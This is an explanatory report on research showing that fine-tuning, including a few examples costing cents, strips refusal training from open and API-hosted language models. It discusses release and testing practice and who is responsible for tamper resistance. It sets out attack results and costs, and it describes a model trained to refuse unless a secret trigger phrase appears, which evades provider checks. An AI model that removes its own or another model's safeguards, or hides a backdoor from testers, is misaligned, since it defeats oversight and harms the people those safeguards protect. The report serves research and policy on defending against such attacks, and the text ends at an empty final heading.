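# Safety training that fine-tuning removes: research findings, release policy and responsibility for tamper resistance

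## Safety training, fine-tuning and open weights

Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. Companies that make chat systems such as ChatGPT depend on it because their models learn from text that includes dangerous information, such as how to make a poison or break into a network. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of examples. A hospital might use it to get a model that writes notes in its house style. Fine-tuning can also remove the refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that a handful of examples was enough, both for a model that anyone could download and for one that ran only on OpenAI's servers.

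### How a chat model is made

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists about 117 billion weights for the larger of the two models, which the company released for download that August. Training makes small changes to the weights until the output improves by some measure. The stages of training differ mainly in the measure they use.

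In pretraining, the first stage, developers train the network to predict the next piece of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. The result is a base model, which has learned grammar, chemistry, programming and much else but is not in the habit of answering questions. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, since both are plausible text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining. Later training mostly shapes how the model uses that knowledge.

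Post-training turns the base model into a chat model. In instruction tuning, developers train it on requests paired with good answers. In preference tuning, they give it two answers to the same request and push it towards the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and developers reward those that human raters or an automatic check approve. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models, describes post-training in this order. Post-training uses much less data than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose experiments copy most of the Olmo 3 procedure, used 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs.

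Safety training uses the same methods. Developers add examples that pair harmful requests with refusals, or reward the model for declining such requests. In Olmo 3's training data, a safety dataset called CoCoNot supplies 10,957 of the supervised examples and 2,203 of the preference pairs, alongside far larger amounts of chat and mathematics data. OpenAI taught gpt-oss to refuse through deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason over written safety rules before it answers.

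Refusal is a learned behaviour, and researchers can track how it develops during training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the share of unsafe answers that twelve released versions of a small Olmo 3 model gave on two sets of test requests. On SORRY-Bench, the share was 39.0% for the base model and 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning for the ordinary chat version. Preference tuning then raised it, and the finished chat model stood at 3.9%. A version trained to reason at length ended at 7.6%. On AILuminate, the chat model's share fell from 35.4% to 4.8% and then rose to 9.8%.

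Nearly all of the drop came with the supervised examples. Some of it was then reversed during later stages of the developer's own pipeline, before any outsider had modified the model. The reversal is only suggestive, because the stages differ in data and objective as well as order.

### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Fine-tuning repeats the supervised stage with somebody else's examples. Each example has three parts: a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions from whoever runs the model), a user's message $u_i$, and the answer $a_i$ that the person doing the fine-tuning would like to see. With $m$ examples, Qi and colleagues write the objective as

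$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i];\ \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the finished model and $\Delta\theta$ for the change to them. The goal is to find the change that makes the target answers as probable as possible, given their inputs.

The logarithm turns the probability of a reply into a penalty. If a furniture shop wants a particular reply to a question about returns, and the model at first gives that reply a probability of 1 in 100, the example adds about 4.6 to the sum. It adds about 0.7 when the probability is one half, and nothing when the probability is 1. A real reply of a hundred words starts from a far smaller probability, but the penalty is calculated the same way.

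Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights in small steps. In each step, the program takes a small batch of examples, works out which way to move each weight to make those answers more likely, and moves every weight a short distance that way. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset, so a thousand examples in batches of ten make an epoch of 100 steps. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of epochs was the only setting the customer controlled.

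The fine-tuning loss includes only the new examples, so no term rewards the model for continuing to refuse requests it refused before. Unless someone adds examples or a penalty to preserve those refusals, whether they persist is a side effect of the training.

Moving every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, and most people who fine-tune avoid it. The usual shortcut is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. For one such matrix $W_0$, in the notation of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the fine-tuned version is

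$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where $B$ is a tall, thin matrix and $A$ a short, wide one. Their product has the same shape as $W_0$, though the two together hold far fewer numbers. The rank $r$ is the narrow dimension that they share, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the add-on counts. Take a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. It holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8 the add-on holds 65,536, which is 256 times fewer.

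*LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reported that it matched the quality of full fine-tuning on OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, while using up to 10,000 times fewer trainable weights and a third of the memory. Changing a large model's behaviour therefore costs a tiny fraction of what it cost to build the model.

### Who can change, watch and withdraw a model

The *International AI Safety Report* grades access to models on a seven-level scale, from models that outsiders cannot access at all to models published with their code and data. Three situations matter for safety training.

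| Access | Who can change the model | Who can watch its use | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only (through an app or by program) | The provider | The provider | The provider |
| Fine-tuning through a provider | The customer picks the examples; the provider runs the training | The provider, which can also inspect the examples | The provider |
| Downloaded weights | Anyone with a copy and enough hardware | Nobody centrally | Nobody |

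With chat access, the weights stay on the provider's machines, and the provider can log conversations, close accounts or quickly replace the model. For example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and went back to the previous version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm.

A fine-tuning API lets customers adapt a closed model without having its weights. The customer uploads a dataset, the provider trains a private version on its own machines, and the customer gets a new address for sending requests to that version. In principle the provider keeps all the controls it had before and can also inspect the training data, but in practice its control is looser. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI,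 that fine-tuning APIs can override the safeguards of hosted models as well.

Once people can download a model's weights, the developer can no longer control it. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o episode with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, which the company could not have reversed. That model has over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Its model card warns that determined attackers could fine-tune away the refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access. A hosting site can delete its own copy, which the *International AI Safety Report* considers a real barrier to casual misusers, but copies on other sites and private disks remain. A developer can therefore release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw an open model. Theft would put a closed model in the same position, though the report identified no confirmed case as of December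 2025.

Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power to run and fine-tune that the danger lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Hardware does limit who can do this work, but their own framework weakens the argument, because one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model. Ordinary users can then download it or use it through someone else's server.

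### Safeguards in the weights and around them

Developers build some safeguards into a model's weights by training it to refuse certain requests and by keeping some knowledge out of the training data. Other safeguards are separate software and procedures, including filters on requests and answers, monitoring for patterns of abuse, identity checks on customers, and the power to close accounts.

Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the safeguards that sit outside it. A filter is a separate program, and running the model without it takes no skill. Casper and colleagues call such tools "trivial" to disable for anyone who has the model. Account checks and monitoring are not part of the download. OpenAI told businesses building on gpt-oss that some of them would need to add their own safeguards to match those around the models on its service. Tse and colleagues still see some use in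 publishing a filter alongside the weights, because it prevents accidents, deters the unskilled and gives honest developers a starting point.

Refusal has no such switch, so a downloader who wants to remove it has to change the model's weights, or its internal activations as it runs. This is called tampering. The most common kind is fine-tuning. Another kind, abliteration, removes refusal by editing the weights directly, without a training run, and has become popular.

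Knowledge missing from a model is also missing from its released weights, so Tse and colleagues are a little too narrow when they write that safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply after release. Their framework rates missing knowledge among the most durable defences available. Users cannot reactivate what the model never learned, though they can still paste the missing material into a prompt or let the model look it up.

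Tamper resistance is a matter of degree. Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that the practical aim is to make harmful tampering sufficiently burdensome. Calling a model tamper-resistant therefore means little without stating how much effort, data and money it would take to undo its safeguards.

### Getting past a refusal, removing it, and adding knowledge

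Public discussion often confuses three different acts. The first is jailbreaking, or prompting past a refusal, which leaves the weights unchanged. The user finds a wording, a role-play or a series of innocent-looking smaller requests that gets an answer from a model that would otherwise decline. Jailbreaking works on closed models as well as open ones, and the user has to repeat the trick in each new conversation. A provider that notices can train against it or block it.

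Removing a model's refusals by fine-tuning changes the model itself, so a plain request is then enough in every conversation, for everyone who has that copy. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, removed the refusals from gpt-oss inside OpenAI before its release to learn what an attacker could do. The refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero and scores on general benchmarks held up, but this training added no knowledge to the model.

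Teaching a model something it did not know is harder than removing its safety training. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with specialist data, strong technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and computer intrusion. The resulting model was still less capable overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold in both fields.

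The released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on one of their biology tests because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it beat the human experts' baseline on the same test. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains from that training partly to the missing refusals and partly to new ability. A low score from a model that refuses is therefore weak evidence about what it knows.

The first question is whether fine-tuning removes a model's tendency to refuse, its underlying knowledge, or some of each, and how much that costs. The second is why research and policy each dealt with only part of the problem. As one symptom, Wallace and colleagues point out that developers of recent open-weight models estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts, which tests only the version they released. The third question is who is responsible for a safeguard once others can alter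 it. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* said it was unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model to cause harm, and in November Tse and colleagues still treated the question as open.

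## Why safety was measured on the model as released (2022–2023)

Developers who tested the safety of language models in 2022 and 2023 sent prompts to a finished model and counted the bad answers. This approach, evaluation as released, tests a model only in the exact form its developer shipped. It measures how the model responds to users' prompts, but not how it would respond after someone trained it further. Anyone could do that with Llama 2, the family of models that Meta released for download in July 2023.

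### What Anthropic and Meta tested

The method took shape in work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic did this with models of up to 52 billion weights. Anthropic paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to chat with its models. Some asked for ordinary help and picked the better of two replies at each turn. Others did red-teaming, which meant trying to provoke harmful replies, such as toxic language or help with a bank robbery, and picking the worse one. The core dataset had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons.

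Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what counted as harmful. When its researchers checked a sample of the workers' choices, they agreed with only about 63% of them.

Crowdworkers also scored the finished models. They chatted with two at once and chose between the replies, and Anthropic turned the choices into Elo scores, the rating system that chess players use. If one model leads another by $\Delta$ points, the share of comparisons it should win is

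$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of comparisons, and one that leads by 200 wins about 76%. These scores rank models against one another, so no particular score means a model is safe. They also cover only what workers could do by chatting with the models.

Bai and colleagues found that models trained only to be helpful were far easier to red-team than models trained to be helpful and harmless. Anthropic made the same comparison in *Constitutional AI* (2022), where it trained harmless assistants from purely helpful ones. The company therefore had models without harmlessness training in 2022, but in these papers it used them as a baseline for judging how well the training worked. Developers of closed models later tested versions without refusals to learn what an attacker might get.

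Anthropic also tested whether its safety training interfered with specialist skills. It gave helpful-and-harmless training to models it had already fine-tuned on computer code, and found that this improved their programming. A customer who fine-tunes a finished assistant trains in the opposite order, so the new training can overwrite the assistant's refusals.

Meta ran a much larger test for a model that it meant to give away. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,351 single prompts and 623 longer conversations designed to draw out unsafe answers. They covered crime, hateful or otherwise harmful activity, and unqualified advice on matters such as medicine or law. Three raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as a violation if most of them gave it a 1 or 2. Llama 2-Chat, the version with safety training, had violation rates comparable to or lower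 than those of ChatGPT and several open models.

Touvron and colleagues warned readers about this comparison. Meta had written the content standards, which probably favoured its own models. Models could also keep their violation rates low by giving short answers. Falcon, an open model that usually answered in a sentence or two, had a violation rate of 3.88%, close to the 4.45% of the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, but raters gave its answers a much lower average score because many were safe but unhelpful.

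Over several months, more than 350 people, including specialists in computer security, election fraud and law, red-teamed successive versions of the model. Besides the violation rate, Meta reported how many successful attacks each person could write in an hour. For the 7-billion-weight model, this number fell from 1.8 to 0.45, which raised the average time per violation from about 33 minutes to more than two hours. An attacker's effort is the right kind of quantity for judging a safeguard, but these attackers could only write prompts and could not fine-tune the model.

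Meta also had red-teamers test whether the models could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues called the findings marginal and said Meta had mitigated them. They added that Meta had tuned the models to avoid subjects such as bioterrorism and to "diminish any capabilities" they might have offered. Prompting the chat model cannot establish that its capabilities were diminished, because a model can refuse to answer even when it has the knowledge.

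### Meta's advice to fine-tune

Meta released each size of Llama 2 as a chat model and as a base model without safety training. It ran automatic tests of truthfulness, toxicity and bias on the base models. On the toxicity test, 24.60% of the largest base model's outputs were toxic, against 0.01% for the chat version. Touvron and colleagues told developers to add safeguards before deploying a base model. The chat models' good results applied to only half of the models Meta released, and someone who wanted a Llama 2 that would not refuse could start from a base model that had never been trained to.

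Meta also encouraged developers to modify the chat models. Its *Responsible Use Guide* (2023), released with the models, told developers that they could train them further even after Meta's own tuning. The guide says fine-tuning "introduces additional layers of safety mitigations", which is true if the developer includes safety data. But its three examples of fine-tuning are summarising documents, answering questions about a passage and sorting reviews into positive and negative, and datasets for these tasks would not normally contain refusals.

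Meta did tell developers to test a fine-tuned model against safety benchmarks and to red-team it. Developers who followed that advice could have discovered that the refusals had weakened. But Meta did not warn them in the guide that this might happen, and those who believed that fine-tuning added protection had less reason to check. Qi and colleagues published their contrary findings in October 2023. Six months later, the sentence about additional layers was still in the Llama 3 edition of Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024).

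*Responsible Use*, a commentary from the Washington think tank New America, said that Meta was placing "a huge amount of trust on downstream developers" and that even well-meaning ones might struggle. Meta's own test results could not help them much, because Meta had tested the weights before the developers changed them.

### Why they tested this way

Anthropic and Meta said openly that they were trying to stop chatbots from giving harmful answers, which was a serious commercial problem. In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* (December 2023), Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar recalled that GPT-3 would produce bigotry in response to an innocent opening phrase. In late 2022, Meta withdrew a science model called Galactica within days because it produced biased nonsense. ChatGPT appeared a couple of weeks later, and Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar credit RLHF with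 making it fit for the public. If the worry is what a chatbot will tell a customer, it is correct to test the chatbot that the customer will use.

This is only a partial explanation, because the testers did think about malicious people. Anthropic's crowdworkers pretended to be bank robbers. Touvron and colleagues wrote that not every user has good intentions and named bioterrorism and cybercrime as concerns. But the attackers they imagined could only type prompts to the model. For the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, Meta listed the kinds of attack it had explored, including false premises, misspellings, metaphors and role-play, which are all ways of wording a prompt.

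Outsiders at the time could reach the leading models only through prompts. Looking back in October 2023, Qi and colleagues suggested that safety training may be enough when users can only prompt a fixed model on the company's servers, and that nobody had designed it to survive later fine-tuning. This explanation fits Anthropic in 2022, which kept its models on its own machines. It does not fit Llama 2, whose weights were available to anyone who accepted the licence. Meta was presenting Llama 2-Chat as a possible substitute for closed products such as ChatGPT, and it seems to have adopted the kind of testing that suited those products. This account of Meta's testing is an inference, since Touvron and colleagues do not discuss the choice.

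Comparability was probably another reason. Anyone can send the same 2,000 prompts to ChatGPT, Falcon and Llama 2-Chat. In July 2023 nobody outside OpenAI could fine-tune the model behind ChatGPT, so a test that involved fine-tuning would have left out the most important competitor. There is also no single correct way to fine-tune, and each choice of data and duration would give a different result. These are good reasons to keep the test of the fixed model but not to stop there, because Meta could have fine-tuned its own chat model on one ordinary dataset and published a second violation rate beside the first.

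The last explanation is that misuse by someone who holds the weights looked like a problem for security specialists, who keep attackers out of systems, or lawyers, who write licences, and not for safety teams. Meta's release plan for Llama 2 is consistent with this. It dealt with bad actors through a licence and an acceptable use policy, and it offered honest developers sample code for filtering prompts and answers. Protecting weights from theft is a security task, but once a company publishes them on purpose, the security team no longer has weights to protect and the safety team has already finished its tests.

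### Warnings that came before Llama 2

Some researchers had already asked what happens when an attacker has the weights. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues), first published in November 2022, eight months before Llama 2, proposed models that resist being adapted to harmful tasks. The August 2023 conference version states that existing tuning methods "do not consider the case where adversaries have access to model parameters".

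Henderson and colleagues found a gap in each of the other available protections. Export controls on chips make it harder to build a large model from scratch, but adapting a finished one takes far less hardware. Licences work only against people the developer can identify and sue. Access rules fail when one person leaks a copy, as had happened with Meta's first Llama. Meta had shared it only with vetted applicants, but it soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Henderson and colleagues concluded that developers should assume weights will get out and make the weights themselves as harmless as possible, as a last line of defence.

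The proposal aimed to make an attacker need so much data or computing to adapt the model that starting from scratch would be as attractive. In a small experiment, a modest language model of an older type was made hard to retrain for identifying a person's gender, while it stayed good at identifying professions. The question was therefore already in print when Meta tested Llama 2, but the experiment does not show that Meta could have built a chat model with this protection in 2023.

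One of their examples is also weaker than they suggest. They cite GPT-J, an open model that somebody fine-tuned on posts from the forum 4chan and then deployed there, as evidence that fine-tuning can remove safety restrictions. But GPT-J was a base model that had not been trained to refuse requests, so it had no such restrictions to remove. The case does support their larger point, that one person can easily adapt a public model to a bad purpose.

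In the spring of 2023, hobbyists began publishing chat models that they advertised as "uncensored". Many had trained base models on conversations that contained no refusals, so they had skipped safety training rather than removed it. Either way, users got a capable chat model that anyone could download and that seldom refused. By December, Narayanan and colleagues mentioned in passing that people had publicly released models with the alignment taken out. These releases did not show how much safety training a model had lost, which academic papers measured only that autumn. But a company planning an open release in the summer of 2023 could already have known that some users would want the refusals gone.

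### Does it matter that refusals are easy to remove?

Narayanan and colleagues argue that the failure of alignment against skilled or well-funded attackers is no cause for panic, because it was never a workable defence against them. In their view, RLHF largely protects ordinary users, who do not want toxic output. Casual wrongdoers, such as a teenager who wants dozens of bullying messages, use chatbot products and lack the time to install and adjust an open model, so refusals help to stop them, along with account bans and filters. But anyone with coding skills or a small budget can fine-tune the alignment away or pay someone to do it, and a government can train its own model. Narayanan and colleagues therefore recommend protecting the places that attackers target, such as social media platforms and software code.

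In March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* added an argument that would hold even if nobody could remove a model's refusals. A phishing email is an ordinary email. The malicious part is the page it links to, which the model has no access to, so a model could be sure of refusing every phishing request only by refusing to write emails. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask general questions about biology. They argue that whether a use is safe depends on the setting, and that the model lacks the context needed to identify harmful requests. They allow exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children.

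If they are right, evaluating models as released was a sensible test of the one thing safety training does well, which is protecting ordinary users from accidental harm. The best reply is that fine-tuning can undermine this protection even when nobody has bad intentions. Qi and colleagues found in October 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken refusals, though less than deliberate attacks do. They give the example of a company that turns a safe model into a tutor for high-school students and relies on the original safety work. Testing the model as released would miss the resulting harm to students.

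The division between casual and determined wrongdoers also assumes that each person removes the safety training themselves, but a casual wrongdoer, such as a teenager, can download a model from which someone else has already removed it. Narayanan and colleagues note that such models exist but do not discuss how they undermine the division.

Narayanan and Kapoor's context argument is strongest for emails and weakest for detailed technical help with weapons, where the request itself often reveals the purpose. They also hold safeguards to a high standard. No safeguard can ensure that a model never helps a bioterrorist, but one that makes the help slower and less reliable may still be worth having. They partly rely on the claim that the dangerous information is already on the internet and that the hard part is laboratory work. That was a judgement about the models of early 2024, and results such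 as the retrained gpt-oss's biology score are a reason to check it against each new generation.

Researchers still disagree about whether anyone can make refusals, or some other safeguard in the weights, hard enough to remove. Narayanan and colleagues accept that making safeguards harder to bypass is useful against casual users. Henderson and colleagues wanted to make them harder to remove for people who hold the weights. If developers can do that with reasonable effort, the case for treating alignment as irrelevant to determined attackers is much weaker. If they cannot, Narayanan and colleagues are right that the defences have to go outside the weights.

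Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people kept treating safety as a property of the model because it suited everyone. A company could use its tests to decide whether to release a model, researchers could work on a technical fix, and blame would be easy to assign if the model failed. They offer no direct evidence about motives, and Llama 2 fits the explanation only in part. Meta told developers that safety depended on the whole product and that some risks were better handled later. This suited Meta in a different way, since it left developers responsible for whatever happened after they fine-tuned the model.

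### Safety and security as separate traditions

In May 2024, people from both sides of this argument published a paper together. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) argued that safety and security had developed separately, with different assumptions and different meanings for the same words, and that AI risk management needs both. Its co-authors included Narayanan and all seven people who wrote the 2023 fine-tuning paper, Henderson among them.

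Safety engineers typically ask how often a system causes harm in use, including foreseeable misuse. Security engineers assume an intelligent opponent who will look for the weakest point, so they ask how much effort the easiest successful attack takes. A violation rate over 2,000 prompts helps answer the safety engineer's question. A security engineer learns very little from it, because an attacker with the weights does not have to draw prompts from Meta's list, or rely on prompts at all.

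*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) similarly argues for one framework, with red-teaming that covers both accidental failures and deliberate attacks. Its recommendations, such as mixed teams and real-time monitoring, suit a model on a company's servers better than a downloaded copy that nobody monitors. For open weights, the useful part of the security tradition is the habit of measuring how much effort an attack takes. Meta had done this for prompt attacks by counting successful prompts per hour. Researchers outside the company produced the equivalent figure for fine-tuning attacks three months after the release.

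## A handful of examples undoes refusal training (October–November 2023)

In October 2023, Qi and colleagues from Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM Research and Stanford removed most of the refusals from OpenAI's closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. They used the fine-tuning API that OpenAI had opened for the model that August. They also fine-tuned an open model, Llama-2-7b-Chat, the smallest chat model in Meta's release, using Meta's published recipe.

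### A test based on the companies' own rules

Qi and colleagues built their test from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. They collected 330 requests, 30 in each of 11 forbidden categories, including malware, fraud, physical harm and invasion of privacy. They left out some forbidden uses, such as medical diagnosis and high-risk government decisions, because OpenAI's unmodified models already complied with most of these requests. The rates measured before fine-tuning therefore slightly understate how often the original models broke the policies.

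GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, using the company's policy, the request and a scoring guide. A 1 meant that the model had declined or changed the subject, and a 5 meant that it had done exactly what the user asked. The harmfulness rate is the share of the 330 requests that scored 5, so each request accounts for about 0.3 percentage points. The rate excludes answers that scored 4, which contained forbidden material but did not fully serve the user's purpose.

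The researchers then fine-tuned the two models on three kinds of data: openly harmful examples, examples with no harmful content that were designed to make the model obedient, and ordinary datasets that developers use to make a model more helpful.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
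| 50 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 obedience examples, nothing harmful (longest training run) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

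The starting rates differ from row to row because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model. The researchers used the same instructions before and after training, so the instructions do not explain the increases.

### Harmful, harmless and ordinary data

The openly harmful examples paired a forbidden request with an answer that complied. None of them appeared in the test, so the models had learned a general habit of complying, not just memorised answers, from as few as ten examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost nearly all its refusals after training on ten examples, while Llama's compliance levelled off at 50. The ten-example run on Llama updated the weights only five times. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training had made relatively surface-level changes to the models, an idea that other researchers took up from 2024.

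Qi and colleagues wrote the obedience examples to test whether a provider could stop such attacks by screening customers' training data. The examples contained no toxic or sensitive words, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. The unmodified models refused every test request even under the obedience instructions, but after fine-tuning they complied with most requests under the same instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose with longer training, from 7.3% after the shortest run in the team's results to 87.3% after the longest.

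The result for ordinary data matters most to honest customers. Alpaca and Dolly are widely used collections of everyday instructions and answers that were not assembled to attack a model. After one pass through Alpaca, Llama fully complied with 53 of the 330 harmful requests, up from one. The loss was much smaller than under deliberate attack, and longer training did not make it worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo's compliance rate fell from 31.8% to 23.0% with further training on Alpaca, possibly because the model had become worse at answering anything. Training Llama more aggressively than Meta recommends generally weakened its refusals further.

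After fine-tuning on ordinary data, both models complied more often with requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than with requests in other categories. Each category had only 30 requests, so any single figure is uncertain, but the pattern appeared with every dataset.

Some of the safety lost when models are fine-tuned on ordinary datasets may be due to harmful examples in the data. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) examined this in LLaVA, a family of models that answer questions about images, and found harmful samples in its training data. Retraining the models without those samples restored only part of their safety, so the clean data evidently weakened refusals as well. Developers therefore can't preserve a model's refusals just by removing harmful examples.

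### What a provider could have caught

As far as Qi and colleagues could tell, none of these training jobs triggered OpenAI's safeguards. They also ran the 100 openly harmful examples through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. Such tools mainly detect toxic or explicit language, which a polite request for help with fraud doesn't contain. The GPT-4 judge gave all 100 examples its highest harm score, so a provider could have built a much better screen in 2023. But the judge did not flag the obedience examples, and no sensible screen would reject a benign dataset like Alpaca.

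Another possible defence is to add refusal examples to the customer's training data. Adding 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, and adding ten to the ten obedience examples cut it from 87.3% to 13.0%. The gain was smaller with Alpaca, where even 1,000 refusals left the rate at 22.1%. No mixture restored the original model's safety. A provider can add refusals to every fine-tuning job, but someone training a downloaded model can leave them out.

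A provider could also test each fine-tuned model before letting the customer use it. Qi and colleagues showed how a harmful model might pass such a test. They trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless the request included a secret phrase. Without the phrase, its harmfulness rate was 4.2%, close to the original model's, so testers who did not know the phrase would have approved it. With the phrase, the rate was 63.3%.

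The team told OpenAI about its results before publishing, and OpenAI later added checks to its fine-tuning service. In January 2024, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI presented the results to lawmakers in a policy brief (Stanford HAI, 2024). The brief said that ten harmful examples had made both models respond to most harmful prompts. This is correct for GPT-3.5 Turbo but slightly overstates the result for Llama, which fully complied with exactly half of the prompts.

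### Four more attacks

Four more papers on similar experiments by other researchers appeared by November. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, attacked eight open chat models from five organisations in the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, used low-rank adaptation on a single graphics processor (GPU) to attack the largest Llama 2 model. Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023), in *BadLlama*, attacked the 13-billion-weight version. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, attacked OpenAI's best model of the time through its fine-tuning service.

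| Study | Model | Examples | Cost | Response to harmful requests, before → after | General ability, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Eight open models of 7 or 13 billion weights | 100 | About one GPU-hour | Complied: 0–25.5% → 98.0–99.5% | Llama 2 13B, average of six tests: 55.8 → 55.1 |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B (also 7B and 13B) | Not published | Under $200 | Refused: 95% → 0.6% | MMLU exam: 62% → 63% |
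| Gade and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 13B | Not published | Under $200 | Refused: 99.0% → 2.1% | Slightly worse on most of eight tests |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 | Under $245 (estimate) | Complied: 6.8% → 94.9% | MMLU exam: 82.0% → 81.3% |

The teams used different requests and counted results differently, so the percentages can't be used to rank the models or the attacks. The four papers come from only three teams, because Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish also co-wrote *BadLlama*.

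The researchers who fine-tuned Meta's models found much the same thing but disagreed about what Meta should have done. In *unRLHF*, a short post on 12 October, Gade, Ladish and Lermen (2023) said they were making a case against releasing model weights. Yang and colleagues wrote that they favour open release and wanted to make it safer.

*Shadow Alignment* has the best evidence that the effect spreads beyond the training data. The attacked models answered nearly all of its 200 test questions on illegal activity, hate speech and malware, although the training examples covered none of those subjects. The training was entirely in English, yet the attacked Llama model complied with 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French, up from about 19% in each language. The effect also carried over from training on single questions to longer conversations, where the model was still giving unsafe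 answers at the second turn in 28 of 30 trials.

Lermen and colleagues compared fine-tuning with a simple prompting trick. The trick lowered the refusal rate of the unmodified Llama models to 35–55%. With the same trick, the fine-tuned 7B and 70B models refused nothing. The researchers later tested requests about copyright, a subject missing from the fine-tuning data, and the 70B model rarely refused those either. A 2024 revision of the paper added Mixtral, a newer open model from Mistral, which lost less than one percentage point on each of two ability tests after fine-tuning.

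Gade and colleagues compared BadLlama, which they made by removing the refusals from Meta's finished chat model, with WizardLM-uncensored, a popular version of Llama 2 13B trained to have no guardrails. WizardLM-uncensored refused 13% of requests on AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful instructions, while BadLlama refused 2%. Human raters found BadLlama more helpful in every category of misuse. Gade and colleagues estimated that the computing for pretraining the 13B model cost about $553,000, and removing the refusals cost less than 1/2,700 of that.

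GPT-4 was harder to fine-tune cheaply, mainly because OpenAI did not yet sell fine-tuning for it to the public. Zhan and colleagues had access through a red-teaming project with the company, and they estimated the price from what GPT-3.5 cost. They allowed $135 for writing harmful prompts, more than half of their total, and about $63 for the training itself. OpenAI responded by blocking some harmful inputs, but the team's training examples still passed its checks when they wrote the paper.

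Zhan and colleagues also found that fine-tuning had not removed all of GPT-4's refusals. They wrote 16 more demanding requests, unlike those in the training data, and the fine-tuned model answered ten straight away and refused six. It answered those six only after the researchers had manipulated the conversation, which did not work on the original GPT-4. A high success rate on a standard list of requests can therefore hide refusals that survive on unfamiliar subjects.

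### How far to trust the numbers

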